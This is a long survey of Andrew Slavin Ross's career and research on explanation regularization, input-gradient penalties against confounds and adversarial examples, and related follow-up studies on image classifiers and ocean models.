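# Andrew Slavin Ross and his research on training neural networks to be right for the right reasons

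## Education, career and the problem he set out to solve

Andrew Slavin Ross is a machine learning researcher whose main subject is neural networks that reach correct answers by following bad rules. He is best known for explanation regularization, which trains a model on the reasons for its predictions as well as on the predictions themselves. He developed it at Harvard between 2016 and 2021 with his adviser, the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez. Since leaving Harvard, he has worked on ocean models and on software for the energy industry.

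### Career

According to his February 2024 CV (Ross, 2024), Ross earned a physics degree from Haverford College in 2011, with a concentration in computer science, and then spent five years at Vermonster, a software company in Boston. He started at Harvard in August 2016 and completed a master's thesis in May 2018 and a doctoral dissertation in May 2021. Between 2018 and 2019 he also interned at Google, where he worked on caching for the database behind advertising reports and on federated learning, which trains one model across many devices without pooling their data.

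Ross was then a postdoctoral researcher at New York University's Courant Institute from August 2021 to June 2022. He next joined Arcadia, an energy data company in Washington, DC, as a senior applied scientist. There he led the technical design of a product that calculates when a battery should charge and discharge, given a customer's electricity tariff, solar panels and pattern of use. By early 2024 it was delivering more than 10,000 results a month. Climate Change AI, a volunteer organisation he belongs to, also lists him at Arcadia on an undated page. The newest dated item on that page is from June 2024, and his employer since then is unconfirmed.

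Ross has a common name and does not always publish under his full name. M2LInES, the climate modelling project he joined at New York University, credits him as "Andrew Ross" for his main paper there, but the preprint gives his full name.

### The Harvard lab and the co-authors

Doshi-Velez leads Harvard's Data to Actionable Knowledge lab. When Ross arrived, she was an assistant professor with a doctorate from MIT who had held a postdoctoral position at Harvard Medical School. In a CV from about 2021, she describes her group as working on machine learning methods to advance healthcare. The lab now describes its field more broadly, as decisions that involve both humans and AI. One of its listed research questions is how to expose the key elements of a model so that an expert can inspect them. Ross's question was similar, but he also wanted the expert's knowledge to change the model.

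Ross's co-authors changed as his research developed. Michael C. Hughes, then also at Harvard, joined Ross and Doshi-Velez on *Right for the Right Reasons*, the 2017 paper that introduced the method. Ross and Doshi-Velez wrote the 2018 paper on robustness by themselves. For the 2020 paper on ensembles, they worked with Leo Anthony Celi, who had already worked with Doshi-Velez on intensive-care data, and Weiwei Pan, a machine learning researcher in the lab and former algebraic topologist. Elena Glassman, who studies how people interact with computers, joined for a 2021 paper based on experiments with human users. Ross also contributed to papers led by other members of the group, including a 2018 study of sepsis treatment.

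One of these side projects shows the kind of medical data the lab handled. In *Assessment of a Prediction Model for Antidepressant Treatment Stability*, Hughes, Pradier and colleagues (2020) asked whether ordinary hospital records can be used to predict which patients will settle on an antidepressant. Ross was the third author, and Hughes had by then moved to Tufts. The team used the records of 81,630 adults with depression from two academic medical centres in New England. They counted a treatment as stable if a clinician continued the same prescription for at least 90 days, and 55,303 of the patients met this definition. They trained their models at one centre, then tested them on held-back patients there and on 26,176 patients at the other.

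The best general model, an ensemble of 512 decision trees, used demographic details and 9,256 kinds of billing and prescription code. It scored 0.661 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate models for each of 11 drugs averaged 0.647, so tailoring the prediction to the drug did not improve it. Hughes and colleagues also compressed the codes into ten "topics", groups of codes that tend to occur together. One of the authors could describe each topic in plain terms: one showed signs of treatment resistance, another menopause. The topics were easier to interpret than the full set of codes, and a simple classifier did almost as well with them, scoring 0.627 compared with 0.628 when it used the demographics and all the codes. Both scores were about 0.03 below that of the tree ensemble, and none of the models predicted well enough to guide treatment on its own.

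### Right for the wrong reasons

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, into an output, such as a label or a risk score. The output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the network, developers supply examples with the right answers and compute a training loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. The training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the loss. Nothing in this process specifies which features of the examples matter, so the network can learn any rule that produces the right answers.

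Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), begins with two stories about learning the wrong rule. In the first, which he borrows, a father on a motorway bridge teaches his son what a sports car is by shouting whenever one goes by. The boy says he has understood, then shouts at an old red Beetle because he thinks all sports cars are red. The second story, which Ross admits is apocryphal, is about an army network meant to spot tanks among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the ones without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to distinguish sunny from cloudy weather.

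In both stories, the examples fit more than one rule. Redness and sunshine are confounds, features that go with the correct answer in the training data but not in later use. The tank network passed a test on pictures the researchers had held back, because those came from the same two days. It failed only on new photographs, which differed from the training data. A difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. Ordinary testing cannot catch this kind of fault if the test data share the confound.

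People resolve the ambiguity by explaining. A father who says "look at how low it is" has ruled out the Beetle. Ross observes that machine learning developers usually rely on other remedies. They may use regularization, which adds a term to the loss that penalizes something besides wrong answers, most often large parameter values, so that training favours simpler rules. They may also choose a network whose structure suits the task, or collect so much data that the wrong rules no longer fit. He objects that the usual penalties and structures do not address a confound that runs through the data. Favouring simpler rules could even make the problem worse, since "red" is a simpler rule than "sports car".

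His serious example is medical, and he takes it from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues. Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were at risk of dying. One of the models consisted of readable rules, and among them was the rule that patients with asthma are at lower risk. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic pneumonia patients straight to intensive care, and the care there was so good that fewer of them died than other patients. But the purpose of such a model is to decide who needs care urgently. A hospital that acted on the rule would have held back the very treatment that made the rule true. (Later in the thesis Ross describes the predicted outcome as readmission to hospital instead of death; the mechanism is the same.)

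The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule, and they decided not to use the neural network, which was more accurate but opaque. Ross accepts that this was the safe choice but finds it unsatisfying. The records held plenty of sound information, and a human analyst who knew about the intensive-care effect could have drawn useful conclusions from them. Ross asks how a learning algorithm could do the same.

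His answer needs a usable notion of explanation. Ross defines an explanation as reliable information about the rule by which a model reached a given prediction, and the kind he relies on most is the input gradient. Suppose a patient's record $x$ has $D$ entries and the model's output is $f(x)$. The input gradient is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each entry:

$$\nabla_x f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_D}\right), \qquad f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla_x f(x)\cdot\delta$$

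The gradient can be called an explanation because, as the second expression shows, it predicts how the output will change when the record changes by a small amount $\delta$. In a neural network with the pneumonia fault, a doctor could immediately spot that the entry for asthma was negative, meaning that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

Input gradients also have a practical advantage over rival methods. LIME, a popular tool of the time, explains one prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a small linear model to the results, which takes too long to repeat for a whole dataset at every step of training. An input gradient is much faster to compute, and it is differentiable, so a penalty on it can be added to the training loss. With this technique, called explanation regularization, the loss increases when the model's explanations are wrong or needlessly complex, as well as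 when its answers are wrong.

Ross argues that forcing a model's explanations to agree with expert knowledge should bring its behaviour into line too, but he states openly that this depends on the explanations describing that behaviour faithfully. Input gradients meet this condition close to the example being explained, because the gradient is a property of the model itself rather than of a simplified copy. Further from the example, they guarantee little. Ross also concedes that gradients can shrink to almost nothing far from the decision boundary, the border where the model's answer changes, and that they do not always match what people mean when they call a feature important.

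Ross calls a model right for the right reasons if its learned rules generalize well and agree with what experts know about the problem. Usually the two go together, as they do with asthma, but they can conflict. Experts can be mistaken, and a rule that looks odd to them may still hold up on new patients. Ross leaves some room for this by using soft penalties, which discourage a model from using features that an expert has marked as irrelevant but don't prevent it from doing so.

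### From the thesis to the dissertation

The thesis has two chapters of results and one of proposals. In the results chapters, Ross penalizes explanations that contradict expert annotations, then uses a general penalty on input gradients to make networks harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to their inputs. The proposals chapter discusses the limitations of gradients.

The main problem with explanations in terms of input features is their level of description. Ross borrows an example from the psychologist Frank Keil. If asked why John took the train from New Haven to New York, one could answer that he had tickets for a Broadway show, or that he moved his right foot from the platform to the carriage and then his left. Both answers are true, but only the first is useful. For an image, the input features are pixels, so an explanation in terms of them is like the answer about feet. An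 expert who wants a network to ignore an abstract property of a scene can't easily specify this pixel by pixel.

Ross considers other forms that an explanation might take. Some of his colleagues had already trained networks so that a shallow decision tree could approximate them. He suggests that experts could mark pairs of examples that a network ought to treat as similar, or work with the concepts that emerge inside a network during training. He also tries penalizing second derivatives, which measure how sharply the model's output curves. On a two-dimensional toy problem, this gave wider, flatter decision boundaries, whereas a very high gradient penalty had pushed the network toward odd regions near the edge of the data where its gradients could fall to zero. But using exact second derivatives multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of inputs, which is over 150,000 for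 images in the standard ImageNet collection.

Three years later, in the abstract of his dissertation, *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross (2021) repeated that explanation tools do not always work at the right level of abstraction and cannot correct the faults they reveal. Besides building explanations into training, he now set out to learn representations that better match human concepts. A representation is a short list of numbers into which a model compresses an input such as an image or a time series. If one of those numbers represented the thickness of a pen stroke in a handwritten digit, for example, an expert could give instructions about thickness instead of pixels. Ross also studied in 2021 whether people can understand such numbers.

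In the dissertation, Ross also tightens the central idea by treating being right for the wrong reasons as equivalent to failing under distribution shifts that should not affect the prediction. Such failures can be measured, for example by changing the lighting while keeping the tanks and counting the errors. An expert still has to decide which shifts should not matter.

### Ocean models and climate work

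During his year at New York University, Ross encountered the same problem in a different science. Climate models divide the ocean into grid cells, typically 25 kilometres across or more, and can't directly represent eddies smaller than a cell. Modellers compensate with a parameterization, a formula that estimates the effects of the missing processes. In *Benchmarking of machine learning ocean subgrid parameterizations in an idealized model*, Ross, Li and colleagues tested how well machine learning can supply that formula.

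They worked with a simplified two-layer ocean that they could run at both high and low resolution, and judged each parameterization by how much closer it brought the low-resolution simulation to the high-resolution one. They tested 148 parameterizations: 105 neural networks, 42 settings of existing formulas, and one equation that a search algorithm had assembled from candidate terms. They trained the networks on an ocean full of swirling eddies, then tested them without retraining on one with long, steady jets.

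The network that ranked first of the 148 on eddies came 129th on jets, where it made the simulation worse than using no parameterization. The equation ranked fourth on eddies and first on jets, partly because people helped build it. When the search ran unsupervised, it produced terms that added quantities with different units, so Ross and colleagues edited the list as it grew and removed whatever looked unphysical. This is a fairly direct example of expert knowledge making a model hold up better under a distribution shift, though the ocean was idealized and the method was quite unlike a gradient penalty. The final equation also involves derivatives up to the seventh order, which may be impractical in a full climate model. *Ocean parameterizations in an idealized model using machine learning*, a later study by other researchers, builds on the benchmark to test a newer type of network.

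Ross has volunteered for Climate Change AI, which promotes uses of machine learning against climate change, since its founding in June 2019. He reviewed grant applications and built most of the organisation's website, including the system that runs its hybrid workshops. His CV, the introduction to his master's thesis and the abstract of his dissertation contain no statement about AI safety as a field or about risks from advanced AI.

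## Penalizing wrong reasons with expert annotations, 2017

In the 2017 version of explanation regularization, an expert marks the inputs that should not affect a prediction, and training penalizes the network for being sensitive to them. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez found that correcting a network's explanations this way also corrected its behaviour on small datasets with planted confounds. Later researchers got mixed results with larger networks and confounds that were harder to work with.

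### The loss function

The expert's knowledge enters through an annotation mask $A$, a table of zeros and ones with a row for each training example and a column for each input feature. The entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should be irrelevant to the prediction for example $n$. Training then minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}, \qquad L_{\text{reasons}} = \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \log p_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

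$p_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The "right answers" term, $L_{\text{answers}}$, is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which falls as the network puts more probability on the correct answers. The "right reasons" term, $L_{\text{reasons}}$, takes the input gradient $g$ of the log probabilities, keeps only the entries the expert has masked, and squares them. The last term is the ordinary penalty on large parameters $\theta$. With a mask of all zeros, the loss reduces to the ordinary training loss.

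An expert could instead mark the relevant features, and the loss could require large gradients there. Ross and his co-authors decided against this because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. They should often be small, since a slight change to even an important feature barely moves the probability when the network is already confident in its answer. The mask has a separate row for each example because a feature's relevance can vary between examples.

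The constant $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers normally choose such a constant by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on validation data (examples held back from training). But if those data share the confound, a network that exploits it will score well, and the best value may appear to be zero. Ross and his coauthors instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are roughly equal in size. In their test, accuracy on unconfounded data peaked in this region, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. Much larger values outweighed the cross-entropy and left the network guessing at random. Most of the experiments used a value of 1,000.

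A small example, not from the paper, shows what the new term adds. A model with two input features gives class 1 the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)})$ and class 2 the probability $1-p$. The input is $(1,1)$, the correct answer is class 1, and an expert has masked the second feature. Weights of $(1,3)$ and $(4,0)$ both give a probability of 0.982 and a cross-entropy of 0.018, although $(1,3)$ relies mostly on the masked feature and $(4,0)$ ignores it. The ordinary parameter penalty is even lower for the weights that rely on the masked feature, since $1^2+3^2=10$ and $4^2+0^2=16$.

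For this model, the gradient inside the "right reasons" term is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,w_d$$

With weights $(1,3)$, the entry for the masked feature is $-0.964 \times 3 = -2.89$, so the penalty is 8.36 before scaling by $\lambda_1$. With weights $(4,0)$, the penalty is 0. If the second feature later changes from 1 to −1, the model with weights $(1,3)$ gives the correct class a probability of only 0.12, while the model with weights $(4,0)$ still gives it 0.982.

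In the two-class case, the formula also gives a gradient of zero at $p=0.5$, whatever the weights are. This point is on the decision boundary, where a small change in a masked feature can flip the prediction. A network can therefore lower its penalty by predicting probabilities close to 0.5 as well as by ignoring the masked feature, though a probability of 0.5 gives a cross-entropy of 0.693 on every example.

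### Experiments with planted confounds

All the experiments in the 2017 paper used a small network with two intermediate layers of 50 and 30 units. The simplest dataset consisted of 5-by-5 images in four colours, which the network had to sort into two classes. In one class, the four corners were the same colour and the three top-middle pixels were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so either rule was enough to classify the images. Without a mask, the network learned the corner rule every time. When Ross and his co-authors masked the corners, it switched to the top-middle rule. Across a wide range of settings in between, it used a mixture of both. Switching took about 1,000 annotated examples, 5% of the dataset. If every batch of training examples included some annotated ones, 50 were enough.

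Masks could also reduce the number of training examples needed. With every pixel except the corners masked, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. But masking only the corners made the network less accurate until it had enough examples, perhaps because the top-middle rule is harder to learn.

For Iris-Cancer, the team added four flower measurements from one dataset to 30 tumour measurements from another, so that the type of flower revealed the diagnosis. The network averaged 92% accuracy on test data with the flower measurements and 81% without them. After training with the flower measurements masked, its accuracy was almost the same with or without them.

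Decoy MNIST is the test that later researchers adopted. It adds a small grey square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The square's shade encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test. Masking the squares restored test accuracy to about 96%, the same network's accuracy on ordinary MNIST.

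The results are clear, but the team had planted the confounds and knew where they were. In Iris-Cancer the mask was the same for every patient, so deleting the four masked columns would have worked too. Decoy MNIST is a somewhat harder test because the square's position varies, but anyone able to mask the square could also paint over it before training.

### Comparison with LIME

The team also had to show that input gradients were good enough explanations to train on. They compared them with LIME, which hides words in text or patches in images. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the two methods picked out the same words with similar weights. On Decoy MNIST, both picked out the grey square. LIME was better at showing that the body of the digit mattered, because it hides larger pieces at a time.

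On Iris-Cancer, LIME missed the confound. It identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, although the drop in accuracy showed that the network depended on the flower measurements. LIME also worked poorly on long documents, because it takes a fixed number of samples and may never hide some of the words.

On a laptop, LIME took between 0.03 and 2.59 seconds per explanation, depending on the dataset, while gradients took between 0.000013 and 0.00052 seconds. At the speeds measured on Decoy MNIST, explaining 60,000 images once would take more than a day with LIME and under three seconds with gradients.

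### Finding other rules without annotations

For cases where no expert is available, or the expert does not know which features are misleading, the paper proposes a procedure called find-another-explanation. It first trains a network with no mask, then computes the input gradients for the whole training set and masks every entry that is at least 67% as large as the largest one. A second network, trained with this mask, has to learn a different rule. The procedure adds the second network's largest gradients to the mask, trains a third network, and continues this way until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then inspects the resulting networks and picks the one with the best reasons.

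With this method, the first network trained on the colour images learned the corner rule, the second learned the top-middle rule, and the third produced noisy explanations and guessed at random. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round restored normal accuracy without annotations marking the squares. On Iris-Cancer, later networks did worse in training but better on test data without the flowers.

The procedure was less stable elsewhere. On the newsgroup posts, test accuracy fluctuated from round to round. On Decoy MNIST, setting $\lambda_1$ too high made the results erratic, and by the last round some networks had gone back to using the squares. More fundamentally, the procedure avoids whatever rule the previous network used, so if that network was right for the right reasons, the next one has to be worse. An appendix to Ross's master's thesis covers a simultaneous version, and he returned to the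 idea in his 2020 work on ensembles.

### Confounds that are hard to mask

Ross and his co-authors acknowledged that annotation takes labour and that masks are hard to specify for pixels. In *Interpretations are Useful* (2019), Rieger, Singh and colleagues tested a case where masking pixels fails. They gave each MNIST digit its own colour during training and inverted the colours for the test. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so no mask can separate them. Ordinary training and the gradient penalty both scored 0.2%. On Decoy MNIST, by contrast, the gradient penalty scored 99.0%, slightly above Rieger and colleagues' own method.

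That method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization, splits the output of each layer into the part due to a chosen group of features and the part due to everything else. It can therefore penalize the contributions of individual pixels without penalizing those of their combinations. This raised accuracy on the coloured digits to 31.0%, which is still poor. The method can also use less memory than penalizing gradients, which requires differentiating twice and more than doubles the memory needed for training. However, *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) notes that contextual decomposition needs custom rules for each type of layer and may not work at all with attention-based networks, which include today's language models.

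Another response is to apply the gradient penalty deeper in the network. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied it to the last convolutional layer, where units respond to larger visual patterns than single pixels. They had trained a network to detect a leaf disease in sugar beet from hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs. The network was 99% accurate, but it recognized diseased samples largely by the nutrient gel around the leaf. A plant biologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason, so the team used one rule to make all the masks.

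After retraining, the network focused on the leaf and often on the disease spots. Its accuracy on the original data fell to 95%. When the team replaced the background of the test images with the average colour of the training images, the corrected network scored 82% and the original 50%. The correction did not fully work for a network trained on ordinary colour photographs, which kept using the background at every setting the team tried. Those images carry less information about the leaf, so the network may have had too little else to learn from.

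### Behaviour between the training points

The "right reasons" term penalizes the gradient only at the training examples. A function can be flat at all of those points and still rise or fall between them. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, proved a version of this for Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that are easier to analyse than neural networks. Even with a gradient of exactly zero at each training point, the output could change with the irrelevant feature unless the function was very smooth overall. A small neural network behaved the same way. Its decision boundary did not depend on the irrelevant feature near each training point but curved in between, and only a strong penalty on all the parameters straightened it. This penalty also weakens the network's response to the features it should use.

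Heo and colleagues proposed changing the masked features directly and training the network to give the right answer anyway. They add to the loss the worst result that any limited change can produce:

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot A_n),\, y_n\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on one example, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry so that only masked features change, and $\kappa$ limits the size of the change. Ross and his coauthors had rejected perturbations in the 2017 paper because these need rules specific to each kind of data, but this version needs only a size limit.

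On a harder variant of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy filled half the image and switched sides, the gradient penalty scored 72.5% and the perturbation methods about 68%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary training. Combining the two approaches raised the score to 96.9%. The gradient penalty alone reduced the model's reliance on the decoy but also weakened its response to the digit. The perturbation methods preserved the response to the digit but did not fully remove the reliance on the decoy, because the worst change is hard to find across hundreds of pixels. Contextual decomposition scored only 14.5%, though Heo and colleagues caution that their set-up differed from the one its inventors used.

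Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, combined the two ideas in one term. They penalize the largest masked gradient anywhere in a region around each training example:

$$\max_{\|\xi\| < \varepsilon} \big\| A_n \odot \nabla_x f(x_n + A_n \odot \xi) \big\|$$

Computing this maximum exactly is infeasible, so they approximate it, in one version with a guaranteed upper bound. On Decoy MNIST, ordinary training scored 63.9%, the 2017 loss 92.2% and the bounded version 97.0%. On film reviews with a planted shortcut, ordinary training scored 50.0%, the 2017 loss 71.4% and a version that searches for the worst gradient 86.8%. The 2017 loss also got worse quickly when fewer examples had masks, whereas the new penalty worked with masks on a fifth of them. The 50 annotations that were enough for the toy images are thus a poor guide to how many other tasks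 need.

### Better explanations without better behaviour

Skin cancer images are the most common medical test of these methods. In one widely used collection, about half of the benign images contain a coloured patch and none of the cancerous ones do, so networks learn that a patch means no cancer. When Rieger and colleagues applied the 2017 loss, performance on images without patches fell from 0.87 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Limited memory forced them to use small batches and kept them from searching widely for good settings, so the result may understate how well the method works. But leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.88, almost as good as the 0.89 from contextual decomposition.

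In the same collection, Heo and colleagues found that the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign images without patches from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered accuracy on cancerous images from 79.6% to 63.2%. The network relied less on the patch but missed more cancers, a bad trade-off for a screening tool. Ghitu and colleagues also saw accuracy improve for the worst-performing group of images while average accuracy fell by nearly ten points.

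Another problem is that a network's explanations may not show how well it will generalize. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks on medical images in which disease was correlated with the hospital or the angle of the scan, then reversed or altered that correlation in the test images. Several methods based on expert masks, including the 2017 loss, helped networks cope with the shift, but how closely a network's explanations matched the masks was not strongly related to how well it generalized. A hospital's scanner may affect the whole image, in which case the confound is not confined to a region that a mask could exclude. In a simpler synthetic test, a network trained on images with scrambled backgrounds generalized well even though its explanations still pointed to the confound.

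In the most direct test, from November 2026, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (*Right for the Wrong Reasons?*) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a colour cast over the whole image. One of the methods they tested penalizes gradients outside the clothing, much as the 2017 loss does. Penalties on explanations increased the share of importance assigned to the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. The team had chosen the penalty strength that gave the best accuracy on this test, so poor tuning does not explain the small gain.

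The same masks were more useful for removing everything but the clothing from the training images, which improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and made the network rely less on the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret the difference through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimize for it. Agreement with an expert's mask is a sign of good reasoning in a network trained normally, but a network trained to agree can learn to do so without much of that reasoning. Their shortcuts were synthetic, and they do not reject explanation penalties in general, especially where the masks reflect real causes. But cutting the confound out of the training images was the better use of an expert's time when it was separate from the object. No method gave large or consistent gains with the colour cast, which covers both clothing and background.

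## Gradient penalties without annotations: adversarial robustness and diverse ensembles, 2018 to 2020

The 2017 loss requires an expert to mark the wrong reasons. In two later papers, Ross and his co-authors used input gradients without such annotations. One paper penalizes a network's sensitivity to every input, which makes the network harder to fool with small changes. The other trains several networks together and penalizes them for relying on the same rule. Later researchers showed that the sensitivity penalty can work on large image networks with smooth activation functions. The evidence for the ensemble method comes mostly from small datasets.

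### Adversarial examples and the uniform penalty

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A person may see no difference between the altered photograph and the original. One of the simplest attacks, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel a small distance $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss:

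$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x)\big), \qquad \ell(x_{\text{adv}}) \approx \ell(x) + \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x \ell(x)\rVert_1$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Tiny changes to many pixels can do so much damage because their effects add up. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the gradient is only 0.01 at each of them and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.78, enough to cut the probability of the correct digit from 0.95 to about 0.43.

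The obvious defence is to make the gradient smaller. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2018, trained networks to minimize

$$\sum_n \Big[\ell(x_n) + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x \ell(x_n)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

They credit the penalty to Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun, who introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation". Backpropagation is the standard way to compute derivatives in a neural network, and training with this penalty takes two rounds of it, one to compute the input gradient and one to differentiate the penalty on that gradient. The penalty is close to the 2017 loss with a mask of all ones, except that it uses only the log probability of the correct class.

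Ross and Doshi-Velez also had a reason to expect more readable explanations. Raw input gradients for images look like noise, so other researchers had developed ways to smooth them. But attackers exploit the raw gradients, so smoothing may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels, and the noise may be a fault in the network rather than in the explanation.

### Transferred and direct attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on a small convolutional network with three datasets: MNIST, house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). They compared it with no defence and with two existing defences: adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, and defensive distillation, which trains a network a second time on the softened probabilities from its first training.

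An attacker who cannot see inside a network can make adversarial examples against a different network, and these often transfer to the first. Networks trained with the gradient penalty strongly resisted these transferred examples on all three datasets. Adversarial training sometimes worked slightly better against changes of up to 0.3, the size used in training, but the gradient penalty generally worked better against larger changes.

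The penalty protected networks less well against adversarial examples designed to fool them directly. The paper describes the penalized networks as apparently vulnerable to such attacks. Ross adds in his master's thesis that their accuracy fell more slowly than that of undefended networks but faster than that of adversarially trained ones. The paper's summary claim that the penalty improves robustness "as much or more than adversarial training" therefore holds only for transferred examples. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training worked best against both direct attacks and ordinary transferred ones.

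Examples made against the penalized networks also fooled every other network, including those with both defences. Ross interprets this as a sign that the penalty makes gradients smaller but more informative, so that following them leads to changes that affect any network. Distillation instead produced gradient masking, a false appearance of security. On MNIST and notMNIST, its gradients shrank to zero, so the attack left the images unchanged, but examples made against other networks easily fooled the distilled network.

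### The study with 11 people

The attacks pushed each image of a digit toward a chosen target digit until the network misclassified it. Ross and Doshi-Velez showed 11 people 30 of these altered digits each and asked which labels a reasonable classifier might give, because labeling an altered 3 as an 8 is hardly a mistake if it really looks like an 8.

On MNIST, people mistook the altered digit for the attack's target digit in 16.4% of cases when the attacked network was penalized, compared with 2.0% for the undefended network and none for the distilled one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3%, 40.0% and 1.7%. The study also counted a network's error as reasonable if a person found the target plausible or could not recognize any digit. On MNIST, 41.8% of the penalized network's errors were reasonable, compared with 26.0% for the undefended network. On SVHN, the figures were 81.5% and 63.3%.

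The differences in unreasonable errors between penalized and undefended networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, so neither was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Even for the penalized network, more than four in five altered MNIST digits did not fool people. The study also left out adversarial training, the strongest competing defense. Ross and Doshi-Velez judged from pictures that the penalty made gradients smoother and easier to interpret, but made no quantitative claim about this.

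They ended by conjecturing that progress on either interpretability or adversarial robustness will probably bring progress on both. In the thesis, Ross adds that he would like to conclude that the penalized networks are right for better reasons, but that doing so would take a larger and more rigorous study.

### Stronger attacks and larger networks

Other researchers had reason to doubt any defence based on small gradients, because several had turned out to rely on masking. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, worked out when a small gradient really does protect a network. If a network misclassifies an image only once its loss reaches $\ell_0$, no change of size up to $\epsilon$ can fool it as long as

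$$\frac{\ell_0 - \ell(x) - \omega(\epsilon)}{\lVert\nabla\ell(x)\rVert_*} \ge \epsilon$$

where $\omega(\epsilon)$ is the largest error of the straight-line approximation within that distance, and the starred norm is the one that matches how the attack is measured. A small gradient helps only if the loss also starts well below $\ell_0$ and does not curve sharply upward.

Finlay and Oberman replaced the second round of backpropagation with an estimate that is faster to compute, which compares the loss at an image with the loss a small step away. Because the estimate also includes the curvature of the loss, penalizing it discourages sharp curves. They then attacked each network in four ways, including one that uses no gradients and so is not affected by gradient masking, and counted the most successful attack on each image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, attacks that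 could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range raised the error rate to 98.9% for an undefended network, 58.7% with the penalty and 46.0% with adversarial training. The penalized network made fewer errors on unaltered images than the adversarially trained one, 9.0% against 16.3%, and trained in less than half the time.

Their penalty also scaled to ImageNet, where training took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, but it gave limited protection. With changes of up to 2/255, the network's top five predictions left out the correct label for 52.8% of images, compared with 90.2% without the penalty. At 8/255, this rose to 95.9%.

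Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came much closer to matching the robustness of adversarial training on ImageNet. They used a modern vision transformer and penalized the sum of the gradient's absolute values on unaltered images only. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, allowing changes of up to 4/255.

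| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| Gradients aligned with image edges | 76.8% | 35.0% |

The penalty reached more than 90% of the robustness of adversarial training with about 60% of the computation. Its effectiveness depended heavily on the activation function, which each unit of a network applies to its input. The common ReLU function has a sharp corner where its gradient jumps, which makes a penalty on gradients hard to minimize. In an older type of network with ReLU, the penalty gave only 6.8% accuracy under attack. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced ReLU with smooth functions, accuracy rose to about 30%, close to the 32% to 33% from adversarial training. This dependence on the activation function may be one reason earlier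 results with the penalty were mixed.

### How the conjecture has held up

The last row of the table reports the most direct test of whether more interpretable gradients make a network more robust. In ordinary networks, the gradients were largest in flat regions of the image, while in robust ones they followed the edges of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its gradients with the edges, without limiting their size. Accuracy under attack rose from zero to 35.0%, about 60% of what adversarial training achieves. This supports the conjecture, though following edges is only a rough measure of how understandable gradients are to people.

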